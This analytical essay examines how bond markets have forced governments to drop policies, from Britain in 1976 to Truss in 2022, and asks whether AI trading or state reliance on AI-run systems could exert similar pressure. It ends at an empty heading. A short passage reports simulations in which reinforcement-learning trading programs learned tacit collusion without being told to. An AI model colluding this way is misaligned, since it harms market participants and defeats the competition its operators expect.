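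The ECB's letter to Berlusconi went well beyond the immediate problem. It called for changes to pay bargaining, which would have done little to reduce the next year's deficit. Draghi signed it as governor of the Bank of Italy, so it looks partly like another case of *vincolo esterno*. Berlusconi was under pressure, but the people applying it may have been using the crisis to get reforms they wanted anyway.

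Another test is whether the government restores its old policy once the pressure eases. Trump raised many tariffs again within four months, which is good evidence that he had not changed his mind. Moury and colleagues found that governments in bailed-out countries also reversed some of the lenders' measures after their programmes ended. France kept its tighter policy after 1983 and later deregulated finance, so by then its leaders probably wanted at least part of the new course. Britain raised corporation tax to 25% in April 2023, well after gilt prices had recovered, but we can infer little about Truss from this because she had left office.

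A lasting policy also does not prove that ministers wanted it. Investors may be calm only because the government has kept its promise, and they might sell again if the government broke it.

Political damage to the leader is the least reliable test. A leader who uses market pressure as an excuse should expect to benefit, while one who gives in to it may have to accept a humiliating loss. The falls of Truss and Berlusconi fit this idea, though both also faced rebellions in their parties. Callaghan lost the 1979 election, but only after a winter of strikes. Tsipras had fought the creditors' terms, yet he won re-election two months after accepting them. Judged by that result alone, he would seem to have wanted an excuse.

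The tests cannot show whether Mitterrand was bluffing about leaving the EMS in 1983, or whether worse budget forecasts alone would have made Clinton drop his tax cut in 1993.

Andy Burnham's first budget in 2026 is even harder to judge, because there is no policy reversal to compare with the market pressure and no abandoned policy to restore when the pressure eases.

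## What made the constraint visible in each case

Observers can date Liz Truss's retreat to the day and compare it with that day's gilt yield. Andy Burnham seems to have changed course before he announced anything, so they can't do the same for him. Most of the other episodes fall in between. The table also includes, as contrasts, Bill Clinton's dropped tax cut, which did not follow a sell-off, and the Japanese government's small retreat in 2026.

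| Case | Signal | How often the public saw it | Announcement to reversal | Who could have relieved the pressure | What the government gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 1976 | Pound and gilt sales | Pound all day | No single announcement; nine months from the pound's first fall | IMF and foreign central banks | £2½ billion of spending over two years |
| France 1983 | Franc and reserves | Franc all day; reserves probably weekly | 22 months from Mitterrand's election | Bundesbank and other EMS partners | Expansionary budget |
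| United States 1993 | Treasury yields, which were falling | All day | About three months from the election | Federal Reserve | Middle-class tax cut |
| Italy 2011 | Spread | All day | 14 weeks from the ECB's letter to the resignation | ECB | A later budget target, then the government itself |
| Greece 2015 | Bank deposits and emergency lending | Deposits monthly; lending ceiling after ECB decisions | 16 days from calling the referendum | ECB and euro-area governments | Its rejection of the creditors' terms |
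| Italy 2018 | Spread | All day | Just under three months | ECB, if Italy accepted a rescue programme | 0.36% of GDP from a planned deficit |
| Britain 2022 | Gilt yields and pound | All day | 10 to 24 days | Bank of England, which did so for 13 working days | £32 billion of £45 billion in tax cuts |
| United States 2025 | Treasury yields | All day | 7 days | Federal Reserve | Most of the higher tariff rates, for 90 days |
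| Japan 2026 | Ten-year yield | All day | Several redrafts, no single date | Bank of Japan | Some wording on monetary policy |

### Five conditions for seeing a constraint

An outsider needs a public signal that updates continuously to see whether the market or the government moved first. Monthly deposit totals, for example, can't show how much money left Greek banks in June 2015 before Tsipras called the referendum on the 27th.

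The policy also needs a dated announcement, and the reversal has to follow soon afterwards. Suppose a country's yield typically moves by 5 basis points a day for unrelated reasons. If these moves are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of time, reaching about 39 basis points after 60 trading days. A 20-basis-point rise caused by the policy would stand out clearly after a day, but after three months it would be hard to distinguish from the other moves.

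The constraint is also easier to see if the government admits that it has changed course. In his *Déclaration de politique générale* (1983), two weeks after Mitterrand chose to stay in the EMS, Pierre Mauroy told the National Assembly that the new measures extended the policy he had presented in November. But Védrine quotes Lionel Jospin, who led the Socialist Party in 1983, as saying years later that Mitterrand felt he was submitting to a penalty imposed from abroad.

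The last condition is a comparison case that the shock did not reach. In 1983, the run on the French franc was probably affecting the countries that an economist would want to compare with France, including Belgium. At a confidential meeting of the Comité des gouverneurs on 8 March, the Belgian governor said that his currency had needed the heaviest support in the EMS the day before. He saw no economic reason for its weakness and was about to raise interest rates by 2½ percentage points. The Italian governor attributed recent pressure on the lira to his partners' difficulties.

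The next table counts a delay as short if it lasted less than a month.

| Case | Continuous public signal | Dated announcement | Short delay | Declared reversal | Unexposed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 1976 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| France 1983 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| United States 1993 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Italy 2011 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
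| Greece 2015 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Italy 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan 2026 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. Italy in 2018 gets a "yes" for comparison because Spanish and Portuguese bonds stayed steady, whereas in 2011 investors were selling several countries' bonds at once. The United States in 2025 gets a "no" because the tariffs hit almost every trading partner.

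Only Britain in 2022 meets all five conditions, which may be why people cite it so often. But the conditions measure how easily an outsider can recognise a constraint, and a strong constraint can fail most of them. France met none of them fully, even though its central bank was supporting the franc with borrowed money.

### What officials knew and the public did not

Anyone with an internet connection could follow gilt yields in September 2022, but the strain on French reserves forty years earlier was much harder to see. European central-bank governors heard in November 1982 that France's external position had worsened very markedly, according to the confidential minutes of the Committee of Governors (1982). Eloire cites a memo on the reserves from 7 January 1983, one of many that the president's advisers marked as confidential.

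Outsiders probably had some information about the reserves. The reference list of *Bank of France's balance sheets database, 1840–1998* includes a 1951 article on the bank's weekly statement, and *French reserves fall on debt repayment*, a news report apparently from 1987, takes its figures from such a statement, so the bank probably published one in 1983 too. But readers could not have worked out from the total reserves alone how much of the money was borrowed.

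Weekly figures can also arrive too late. In August 1993, after the run on the franc had ended, The Independent used the bank's balance sheet to show that its foreign liabilities had risen by 188.6 billion francs in a week. Most of the damage may have occurred on 30 July, the last trading day before the exchange-rate mechanism collapsed.

*Importée ou interne* (2023) combines newly collected data on central-bank interventions with exchange rates and interest rates to measure daily pressure on EMS currencies in 1992 and 1993. It shows that pressure started building well before the Danish referendum on the Maastricht Treaty, where accounts of the crisis usually begin. This kind of measure can reveal pressure that a calm exchange rate hides, as the franc's did in February 1983.

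The French public learned of the 1983 crisis before it ended. While ministers were still bargaining in Brussels, NZPA-Reuter's *France in currency row* reported several weeks of turbulence and France's threat to leave the EMS. Readers knew the franc was in trouble, but not how much the Banque de France had left to spend.

The Committee of Governors' *Procès-verbal de la 175e séance du Comité des gouverneurs des banques centrales* (1983) records that in April the Bundesbank's president, Karl Otto Pöhl, said any technical changes to the system should be made discreetly, without the noise of the March realignment. Renaud de la Genière, the French governor, called the EMS a "very useful" constraint because the threat of realignments encouraged wiser policies. He added that market exchange rates had since moved much less than the official ones. An outsider who judged the run by the official devaluation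 would therefore have overestimated how far the franc fell in the market.

### A visible price with a hidden cause

In Britain in 2022, anyone could see bond prices, but part of the explanation for their fall was not public. Yields rose at a daily rate not seen since November 1988, according to Ilzetzki's *UK Financial Crisis of 2022* (2024). He writes that the conventional view, then and since, is that this was a sovereign debt crisis, in which investors doubt whether a state can manage its debts.

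*The Truss/Kwarteng Mini Budget*, from the British economic research institute NIESR, gives the more specific explanation that investors assumed more unfunded tax cuts would follow and had seen Truss and Kwarteng disregard the Treasury, the Office for Budget Responsibility and the Bank of England. This fits Kwarteng's remark that there was "more to come". But no one could tell from the yield alone how much of its rise came from these worries and how much from pension funds that had to sell. Economists later needed confidential trading records to estimate the funds' share.

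### Event studies over short windows

Economists often estimate the effect of an announcement with an event study, as Balduzzi and colleagues did with Italian political news. They measure how far a price moved within a short window around the news, then subtract the movement they would have expected anyway. For a bond yield, the calculation might be:

$$\text{unexplained change} = \Delta y - (a + b\,\Delta y^{*})$$

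Here Δ*y* is the change in the country's yield, Δ*y*\* is the change in a foreign yield, and *a* and *b*, estimated from ordinary days, describe how the two yields normally move together.

GlobalCapital's *How not to cure the sick man of Europe* (2022) reports that the five-year gilt yield rose by just over 57 basis points on the morning of the mini-budget. Suppose foreign yields rose by 10 basis points that morning, gilt yields normally move nine-tenths as much, and *a* is zero. The unexplained rise would then be about 48 basis points.

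A window covering only that morning misses much of what made the crisis severe, because it ends before Kwarteng's "more to come" remark and most of the forced selling. NIESR finds that the ten-year yield rose by a little over one percentage point from 21 to 27 September. This longer window includes the remark, but also the Bank of England's announcement on 22 September, when yields were rising in other countries too. The two figures are for bonds of different maturities, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate what happened in between.

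An event study also misses price changes that came before the event because investors expected it. GlobalCapital reported that the pound fell five cents in Truss's first 17 days in office, and only part of that fall came after Kwarteng's speech. If dealers were already selling pounds because they expected her tax cuts, a study that starts with the speech leaves out the effect of those sales.

Like the research on Italian spreads, an event study measures how a policy affects prices, but not whether the government responds to the change. For example, the fall in yields when Trump paused his tariffs can't show why he paused them.

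### Synthetic comparison countries

Some effects take months to appear and need a longer comparison. The synthetic control method builds an artificial country from a weighted average of real ones, choosing the weights so that the average closely follows the country of interest before the event. The estimated effect in each later period is the gap between the two:

$$\hat{\alpha}_t = Y_t - \sum_{j} w_j\,Y_{jt}$$

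*Y* is the outcome in the country of interest, *Y<sub>j</sub>* is the outcome in comparison country *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that country's weight. Suppose country A's yield has always been halfway between those of B and C, so B and C each get a weight of one half. After an announcement in A, its yield is 4.5%, while B's is 2.5% and C's is 4.5%. The artificial country's yield is 3.5%, so the estimated effect on A's yield is one percentage point.

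The Brexit vote of 2016 suits this method because it has a clear date and, as *A Relaxation Approach to Synthetic Control* (2025) notes, the result largely surprised markets. An earlier study, *Dynamical systems theory for causal inference with application to synthetic control methods* (2018), compared Britain with a pool of 30 other rich countries. It had to assume that the vote did not affect them, which is questionable for Britain's close trading partners. Half of its ten quarterly figures after the vote were forecasts, so any gap depended partly on what forecasters expected Brexit to do.

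Money moving between regions can distort a comparison of their economies, as may have happened after Catalonia declared independence in 2017. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference for Synthetic Controls* (2022) estimates, with 95% probability, that Catalan GDP was between 0.3% and 1.6% lower afterwards, and cites research that found a large outflow of bank deposits. The regions that received this money may have grown faster as a result. If Catalonia lost 1% of its GDP and the comparison regions gained 0.2%, the gap would be about 1.2%, which overstates the loss.

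Bond spreads have the same weakness. When investors sell Italian bonds and buy German ones, Italy's yield rises and Germany's falls, so the spread widens by more than Italy's borrowing cost rises.

Researchers can check the method by pretending the event happened earlier. *Synthetic Control Method with Mixed Frequency Data* (2026) estimates that the American tax cuts of 2017 had an average effect on GDP of 1.06 percentage points from 2018 to 2023. With a false start date of 2013, the estimated effect was only 0.24 points, which is reassuring. But the false test stops in 2017, so it can't show whether the comparison held up during the pandemic. The 90% range for the main estimate is also wide, from 0.11 to 2.20.

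City AM's *Rachel Reeves or Liz Truss* argues that Truss did not crash the economy with her mini-budget, because the economy did not crash. Her critics can reply that the quick reversals saved it, which the article calls "pure speculation". Even a perfect synthetic comparison could not settle this, because it would estimate the combined effect of the budget and its reversal, not what would have happened if Truss had kept her tax cuts.

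### Governments that kept their policy

All but one of the main cases in this comparison were included because a government retreated under financial pressure, so they can't show how often such pressure works.

Suppose 100 governments announce policies that investors dislike. Forty face a sell-off, and ten of those retreat. Of the other 60, nine drop their policies for unrelated reasons. A historian who studied only the ten retreats would find a sell-off every time, but would miss the 30 governments that kept their policies despite one. Overall, 25% of governments retreat with a sell-off and 15% without. Even that gap might exaggerate the effect of sell-offs, because a badly prepared policy is more likely both to alarm investors and to fail in parliament.

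The US government did not give way to the bond market over Donald Trump's tax cuts. Trump signed them in July 2025, although the thirty-year Treasury yield had risen above its tariff-crisis peak in May, while Congress was working on the bill. He could suspend the tariffs by himself, but he needed Congress for the tax bill, and his party wanted to pass it.

The example shows that Trump kept his policy while yields were high. It doesn't show how much of the rise in yields the bill had caused, because investors had other reasons to sell Treasuries that May.

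British governments have also lived with yields above the 2022 peak, as City AM reported as early as January 2025. These cases are weaker examples of defiance than Trump's tax cuts because no single announcement had triggered a sell-off for the government to resist.

Defiance can also be temporary. In October 2018, Italy's coalition stood by its 2.4% deficit target as its bond spread widened. At the end of that month it looked like a government that had resisted the market, but it gave way by Christmas. It is still too early to tell whether Sanae Takaichi will stand by her food-tax relief.

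A fair count would also include the governments that resisted, which would make bond markets look weaker, and the plans that ministers dropped before announcing them, which would make bond markets look stronger. Researchers can find many cases of resistance in newspapers and price data, but they mostly have to wait for the archives to learn about the dropped plans.

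## Whether AI-driven trading would make bond markets discipline governments faster

The five-year gilt yield rose by more than half a percentage point on the morning Kwasi Kwarteng announced his tax cuts in September 2022. The government took another ten days to withdraw the first of them. AI could speed up investors' reaction, but they already reacted within hours. It is more likely to change how suddenly and how far bond prices fall.

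### How much bond trading is automated

Software already handles much of the trading in government bonds, but people still negotiate many of the largest deals. Investors and dealers traded about $1 trillion of Treasuries a day in 2025, 55% of it electronically, according to The DESK's *US Treasury e-trading declined in 2025*. The electronic share had fallen four percentage points because traders were arranging more complex packages of bonds, swaps and futures by voice. In Europe, electronic venues handled half of sovereign bond trading by value. *European Secondary Market Data Report H2 2025* (2026), from the bond-market trade body ICMA, shows that deals of €25 million or more made up 5% of trades but 48% of the value, and that traders still mostly arranged these large deals privately.

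Electronic trading isn't always automated, since a fund manager may still start a trade by clicking a button. The most automated part of the market is the order book, a list of binding offers to buy and sell that other traders can accept instantly. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *The evolution of the U.S. Treasury CLOB* puts trading on Treasury order books at $195 billion a day in the first half of 2025. Most of the offers there come from non-bank firms whose strategies are fully automated. These order books handle a little over 40% of trading between dealers, but traders elsewhere in the market treat their prices as the current price of a Treasury.

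Most of this automation follows rules that people have set. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025) described trading firms that used AI to improve price predictions, mostly within rules-based systems that a person supervised. Autonomous trading models did not seem to be widely used. In a 2024 survey of British finance, firms said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. AI has improved a lot since then, so these figures may be out of date.

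Newer AI could add three things to older trading programs:

- **Reading.** An older program can sell when a price crosses a set level, but it can't work out what a budget means. A language model can compare a 200-page budget with last year's and pick out a tax cut with no stated funding.
- **Forecasting.** Models can find patterns in more kinds of data, including social media. But the Bank of England warns that neural networks can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and there have been few budget crises to train them on.
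- **Executing orders.** Software can split a large sale into small ones to limit its effect on the price. None of the largest dealers offered clients such programs for Treasuries in 2022, according to *For US Treasury algos, dealers get with the program*, but four banks now do so through Bloomberg.

### Which steps AI could shorten

A policy has to pass through several steps before bond investors can force a government to drop it.

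| Step | Time it takes | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| News: investors learn of the policy | Seconds | Very little |
| Judgement: they decide what it means for inflation and repayment | Minutes to days | Could reduce days of analysis to minutes |
| Trade: they sell | Seconds for small orders, longer for large ones | Could automate more of the large orders |
| Price: yields rise | Seconds to weeks | Could make the rise more sudden |
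| Budget cost: the state refinances at higher rates | Years | Nothing directly |
| Political response: ministers change the policy | 7 days in the United States in 2025, 10 to 24 in Britain in 2022 | Very little |

If yields jump and fall back within an hour, the state pays more only on bonds it sells during that hour. Official forecasts also smooth out short jumps. Britain's forecaster averages yields over about ten days, so a rise of 50 basis points on one of those days would raise the average by only about 5 basis points.

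In the week before Donald Trump paused his tariffs in April 2025, investors at first bought Treasuries for safety. Faster software might have started selling them sooner or just bought them more quickly.

### Two flash events

Prices in automated markets sometimes move very far in minutes and then recover, which traders call a flash event. On 15 October 2014, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 16 basis points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning. Its range for the whole day was 37 basis points. Larger swings had occurred on only three days since 1998, all after major policy announcements. The main news that day was a slightly weak retail sales report, released an hour before the sharpest move.

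Staff from five American agencies examined the trading records for the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015) and found no single cause. Funds that had borrowed to bet on higher interest rates had been closing those bets, which pushed yields down. During the twelve minutes, bank dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered almost no bonds for sale. Automated trading firms kept theirs narrow but reduced the amounts they were willing to trade. These firms accounted for more than half of the trading the staff studied, but only about 20% of all Treasury trading, according to Capital Markets in Africa's *Big Banks Hold Flash Boys at Bay With Grip on Treasuries Trading*.

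The pound fell even faster on 7 October 2016. Shortly after midnight in London it dropped from $1.26 to about $1.25 in eight seconds, and half a minute later it traded at $1.15. By 12:20 a.m. it had recovered to about 2% below where it started. The BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a study by a group of central banks, attributes much of the selling to dealers who had traded currency options. To limit their risk, they had to sell more pounds as the pound fell, and some had automated those sales.

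Many firms that normally traded pounds stopped quoting prices for between two and thirty minutes. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, finds that their withdrawal made the pound's fall worse. Some systems restarted on their own, but many needed a manager's approval, so automation made it easier to leave the market than to return.

The pound began to fall ten seconds before the *Financial Times* published an article that night about the French president demanding tough Brexit negotiations. Early commentators blamed the article for the crash. Without records accurate to the second, the crash would have looked like investors' reaction to Brexit policy.

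Neither event put much pressure on a government. Treasury yields fell in 2014, which if anything made borrowing cheaper for a few minutes. Gilts moved quite a lot but in an orderly way when trading opened the morning after the pound's crash. The central banks worried more about a future flash event that did not correct itself and left prices at a level the economy did not justify. In a euro-area country, this could start the kind of self-fulfilling crisis that Paul De Grauwe described, though it hasn't happened yet.

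### How AI could make a sell-off worse

The Bank of England's main concern about AI in markets is that many firms might use the same few models or data sets, and so buy and sell together. Suppose 100 funds each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to sell after a budget. If their mistakes are independent, about five funds sell, and other investors can easily buy from them. If all 100 use the same model, usually none sells, but one time in twenty they all do. Mistaken sales average five in both cases, but only the second can produce a crash. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about learning programs, which is that markets can absorb the errors of naive traders only if those errors are not too alike.

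The buyers of government bonds have also changed. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds now account for majority of electronic UK gilt trading* puts hedge funds' share of that trading, though not of gilt ownership, at around 63%. The share of pension funds, insurers and similar investors fell from 45% to about 26% between 2021 and 2025. Many hedge funds borrow to buy bonds and may have to sell when prices fall, as some pension funds did in 2022. If their risk models all trigger sales after a similar loss, they could sell together even when they disagree about the government's policy.

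AI could also prevent some of these sales by helping funds forecast their cash needs more accurately, so that they could keep more in reserve. The Bank of England accepts that this would make fire sales less likely or less severe. It also warns that models might learn that crises are profitable and trade in ways that make them more likely, though it presents this as a scenario and gives no example of it happening. A government could not stop such selling by changing its budget, because its policy would not be the cause.

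### Experiments with AI traders

The best evidence that AI might reduce herding comes from Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave language models the kind of trading decisions that people had faced in earlier laboratory experiments. In such experiments, each trader usually receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides whether to buy or sell. A trader who ignores the hint and follows the others is herding.

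Herding is sometimes sensible. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader receives a hint about which it is that is right 70% of the time. Two traders receive good hints and buy. A third receives a bad hint, which cancels out one of the good ones, leaving a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. If the price is still 50, the third trader should follow the others and buy. But if the first two purchases have raised the price to 84, as they should in an efficient market, the third trader should sell.

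Hansen and Lee found that the models made more rational decisions than people and relied mostly on their own hints. The models still showed some human biases, and they could be made to herd by telling them to maximise profit when herding was the best choice. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of the research at a central-bank conference, the economist Haoyang Liu noted that AI could in theory either increase or reduce herding.

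The result carries over to government bonds only in part. Funds want to maximise profit, so the version of the experiment with more herding may be more realistic. A bigger problem is that if every fund asks the same model to read the same budget, they all receive the same hint and can sell together without copying one another. The experiment also does not test what happens when a lender demands cash by the next morning.

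*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* summarises simulations in which Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested several trading programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The programs had information about an asset that the rest of the market lacked. They learned to trade less on it than competing traders would, which raised their profits, and they did so without communicating or being told to cooperate.

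Two funds can each earn more by selling less than they would if they competed. For example, both might know that a bond trading at 100 is worth 96, and that every €100 million they sell lowers the price by 1. If they compete, each sells about €133 million, the price falls to 97.3, and each gains about €1.8 million by selling at that price. If each sells only €100 million, the price falls to 98 and each gains €2 million. But either fund could make €2.25 million by selling €150 million while the other sold €100 million, so each needs some reason not to sell more.

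Dou and his colleagues found two reasons trading programs may limit their trades. First, a program may learn that if it trades too much today, the others will trade aggressively tomorrow and reduce its profits. This happens only when prices are not too efficient and the programs' information advantage is not too large. Second, a program that loses money on a large trade by chance may stop making large trades, even if they would be profitable on average. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, and this can happen even in an efficient market.

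This kind of collusion would tend to delay market discipline of governments, because bond prices would reflect bad news about a budget more slowly. In the example, the price falls only to 98 instead of 97.3. But in the simulations, collusion also made assets harder to trade, so a fund that had to sell could push the price down further.

Thousands of investors trade government bonds, which should make collusion among them difficult. Collusion seems more plausible among the firms that quote prices all day. On the day of the 2014 flash event, the ten most active automated trading firms accounted for more than 90% of Treasury trading by firms of that kind. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which competing price-quoting programs learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices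 wider than full competition would allow. A wider gap would raise the cost of trading bonds, and investors might eventually want a slightly higher yield to hold them.

### Can central banks keep up?

Central banks can use the same technology to watch for trouble. In April 2026 the Bank of England told MPs that it was running simulations of AI risks, focusing on herding, and rejected their criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, had raised the risk of herding a year earlier (Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025)).

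Better monitoring might have helped the Bank of England act sooner in September 2022. But a central bank also has to decide whether it should help. For example, faster software would not have settled the argument over the European Central Bank's freeze on emergency lending to Greece in 2015.

Exchanges can respond within seconds by pausing trading automatically, but this has risks. In October 2016 the main futures exchange paused trading in the pound several times. Some automated firms used its prices to set their own, so the pauses may have led them to stop trading elsewhere too.

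### What AI investors would watch

Layna Mosley argues that investors in rich countries follow only a few headline figures because studying more isn't worth the cost. If she is right, cheap AI could lead them to study more. A fund that values a study of pension laws at €2,500, as in the earlier example, would not pay an analyst €20,000 for it, but it might pay €200 for a model to do the same work.

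Governments might then find it harder to satisfy investors with a good total alone. Suppose two governments both plan a deficit of 3% of GDP. One pays for its spending with a permanent tax, while the other relies on a one-off asset sale and cuts it has not yet specified. An investor who reads only the total treats them the same, but one who can easily check the details might charge the second government more interest. The same scrutiny could help a government that borrows for a well-planned investment, because investors could consider the plan as well as the larger deficit.

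Reading policy details with less effort is useful to investors only if those details help predict inflation or repayment. Mosley's later finding that tax and labour reforms barely moved bond markets suggests many do not. A language model could summarise such a reform in seconds but still fail to predict whether it would raise or lower revenue. Models trained on financial commentary might also repeat its shortcuts, such as judging Portugal by events in Greece.

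Finance ministries can buy the same models as investors. Before publishing a budget, officials could use several of them to predict how bondholders would react, and ministers could drop a measure if the predicted reaction was bad. Investors would then have constrained the government before trading any bonds, as they may have done with Andy Burnham.

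## Whether the performance of AI-run systems could discipline governments

AI could also put pressure on governments without involving bond markets. A state might come to rely on AI to produce goods, run public services or generate tax revenue. If a new policy then made those systems slower, costlier or less profitable, ministers might drop it, much as Liz Truss dropped tax cuts that had raised gilt yields.

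An AI-run system here means a line of production or a public service in which AI makes most of the routine decisions. A performance signal is any published or observable measure of how well the system works, such as its output, cost, error rate or downtime. Such a signal could change a policy only if the policy made it noticeably worse and the government had no cheap substitute for the system.

The idea that the performance of AI-run systems could discipline governments is a conjecture. No government yet depends on AI for most of its revenue or services, so the evidence comes from partial parallels, such as disputes with AI companies and research on international rankings.

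### Would governments still need their citizens?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain why a state might come to depend on AI more than on its people. They accept that elections make governments serve citizens, but think the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers may matter more. For example, a government that needs skilled workers has a reason to fund schools. Such reasons weaken if AI does most of the work and replaces many soldiers and police officers. They compare a state in this position to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens.

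Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument and quote a formula from two economists, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. It gives the most that a government could collect from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, roughly the US share, the maximum is 46% of GDP. If AI raises capital's share to 80%, the maximum falls to 18%. A government would then probably have to raise much more from AI companies' profits or from taxes on consumption.

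The comparison with oil states is contested. In a 2011 article, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appears after the 1970s, once governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. Irwin and colleagues wrongly group Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. Citizens may therefore lose political influence without becoming poor when the state no longer needs their taxes.

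Pensioners are another problem for the argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in the military, yet governments find their benefits especially hard to cut because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count in a state that still needs millions of people to cooperate, and that nobody has seen elections work in a state that doesn't.

AI-run systems might put pressure on governments mostly through the companies that own the systems. In that case, ministers would have less reason to worry about citizens' complaints when a public service got worse.

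### Four ways the pressure could work

| Route | Signal | Who acts | What the state loses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners move investment | Planned data centres, profits declared for tax | Owners and investors | Tax revenue and future capacity | Older research on other kinds of capital; conjecture for AI |
| Service quality falls | Waiting times, errors, downtime | Users, then voters and parliament | Public support | Conjecture |
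| A provider withdraws or sets terms | A refused use or a missing product | One company | The system itself | Two disputes in 2026, in which the government has not given way |
| Rankings embarrass the government | Place in a league table | Ministers and officials, perhaps investors | Reputation, perhaps investment | Research on a ranking of business rules |

Data centre owners can put pressure on a government by moving investment, a mechanism that Charles Lindblom described in 1982. For example, a government announces a higher tax on AI companies' profits, the owners build their next data centre abroad, and some years later the state has less to tax. A finished data centre is about as hard to move as a factory, but a data centre in another country can often run the same model, so the work can move there.

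Companies can move profits abroad even faster. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies already avoid tax by transferring their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Suppose a government taxes €100 billion of AI profits at 20% and collects €20 billion. It then raises the rate to 25%, and the companies respond by declaring 30% of their profits in other countries, without moving any AI systems. The government now collects €17.5 billion.

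A different tax could weaken this pressure. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and companies bill for. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a final customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents, wherever the data centre was. To escape the tax, a company might have to stop serving the country's customers.

### When a provider sets terms

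The nearest real case of a provider setting terms for a government is the dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and his defence secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic and threatened the company's contract with the department, worth up to $200 million.

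The department therefore chose to lose the system rather than accept the terms, although it apparently still wanted the technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days earlier Hegseth had proposed making Anthropic supply the department under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs. Officials also kept discussing possible uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The department was probably able to remove Claude because it could turn to other suppliers. If a single company's model had been running its payroll or supply lines, its position would have been much weaker.

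Two courts have since disagreed about the government's actions. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different rule. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing military functions (ETV Bharat (2026), *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

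Anthropic had stated its conditions and could have dropped them, so it was bargaining with the government. In that respect it was more like the IMF in 1976 than the thousands of investors who sold gilts in 2022.

A dispute between Apple and the European Commission shows how hard it can be to say who caused a withdrawal. On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said it would not initially be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals equal access. According to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026), Apple said the Commission's reading of the law would expose users' data to any assistant, and that the Commission had rejected Apple's plan to phase in a safer solution over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman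 replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that the company had merely asked for an exemption.

Fakti.bg's *Apple vs. EU* reports that Brussels sees the delay as an attempt to publicly pressure regulators. If so, it has not worked yet. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, a German news report, says that Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones when Apple released test versions of iOS 27.3, and that Apple gave no start date.

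The Commission could hold out partly because no public service depends on Siri. Apple also had something to lose, since Europe, including non-EU countries, accounted for nearly 27% of its sales in its latest financial year, according to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*. A delay does not necessarily mean that either side will give way. Infobae's *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (2026) notes that an earlier set of Apple's AI features reached the EU about five months late.

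Researchers could at least measure what EU users are missing. Siri AI has worked on Macs in the EU since September, and ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* says the restrictions do not cover Britain. Comparing iPhone users in Ireland with those in Britain might show how much difference the assistant makes, but not whether the law or Apple's choice kept it off iPhones in Ireland.

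### Rankings as pressure

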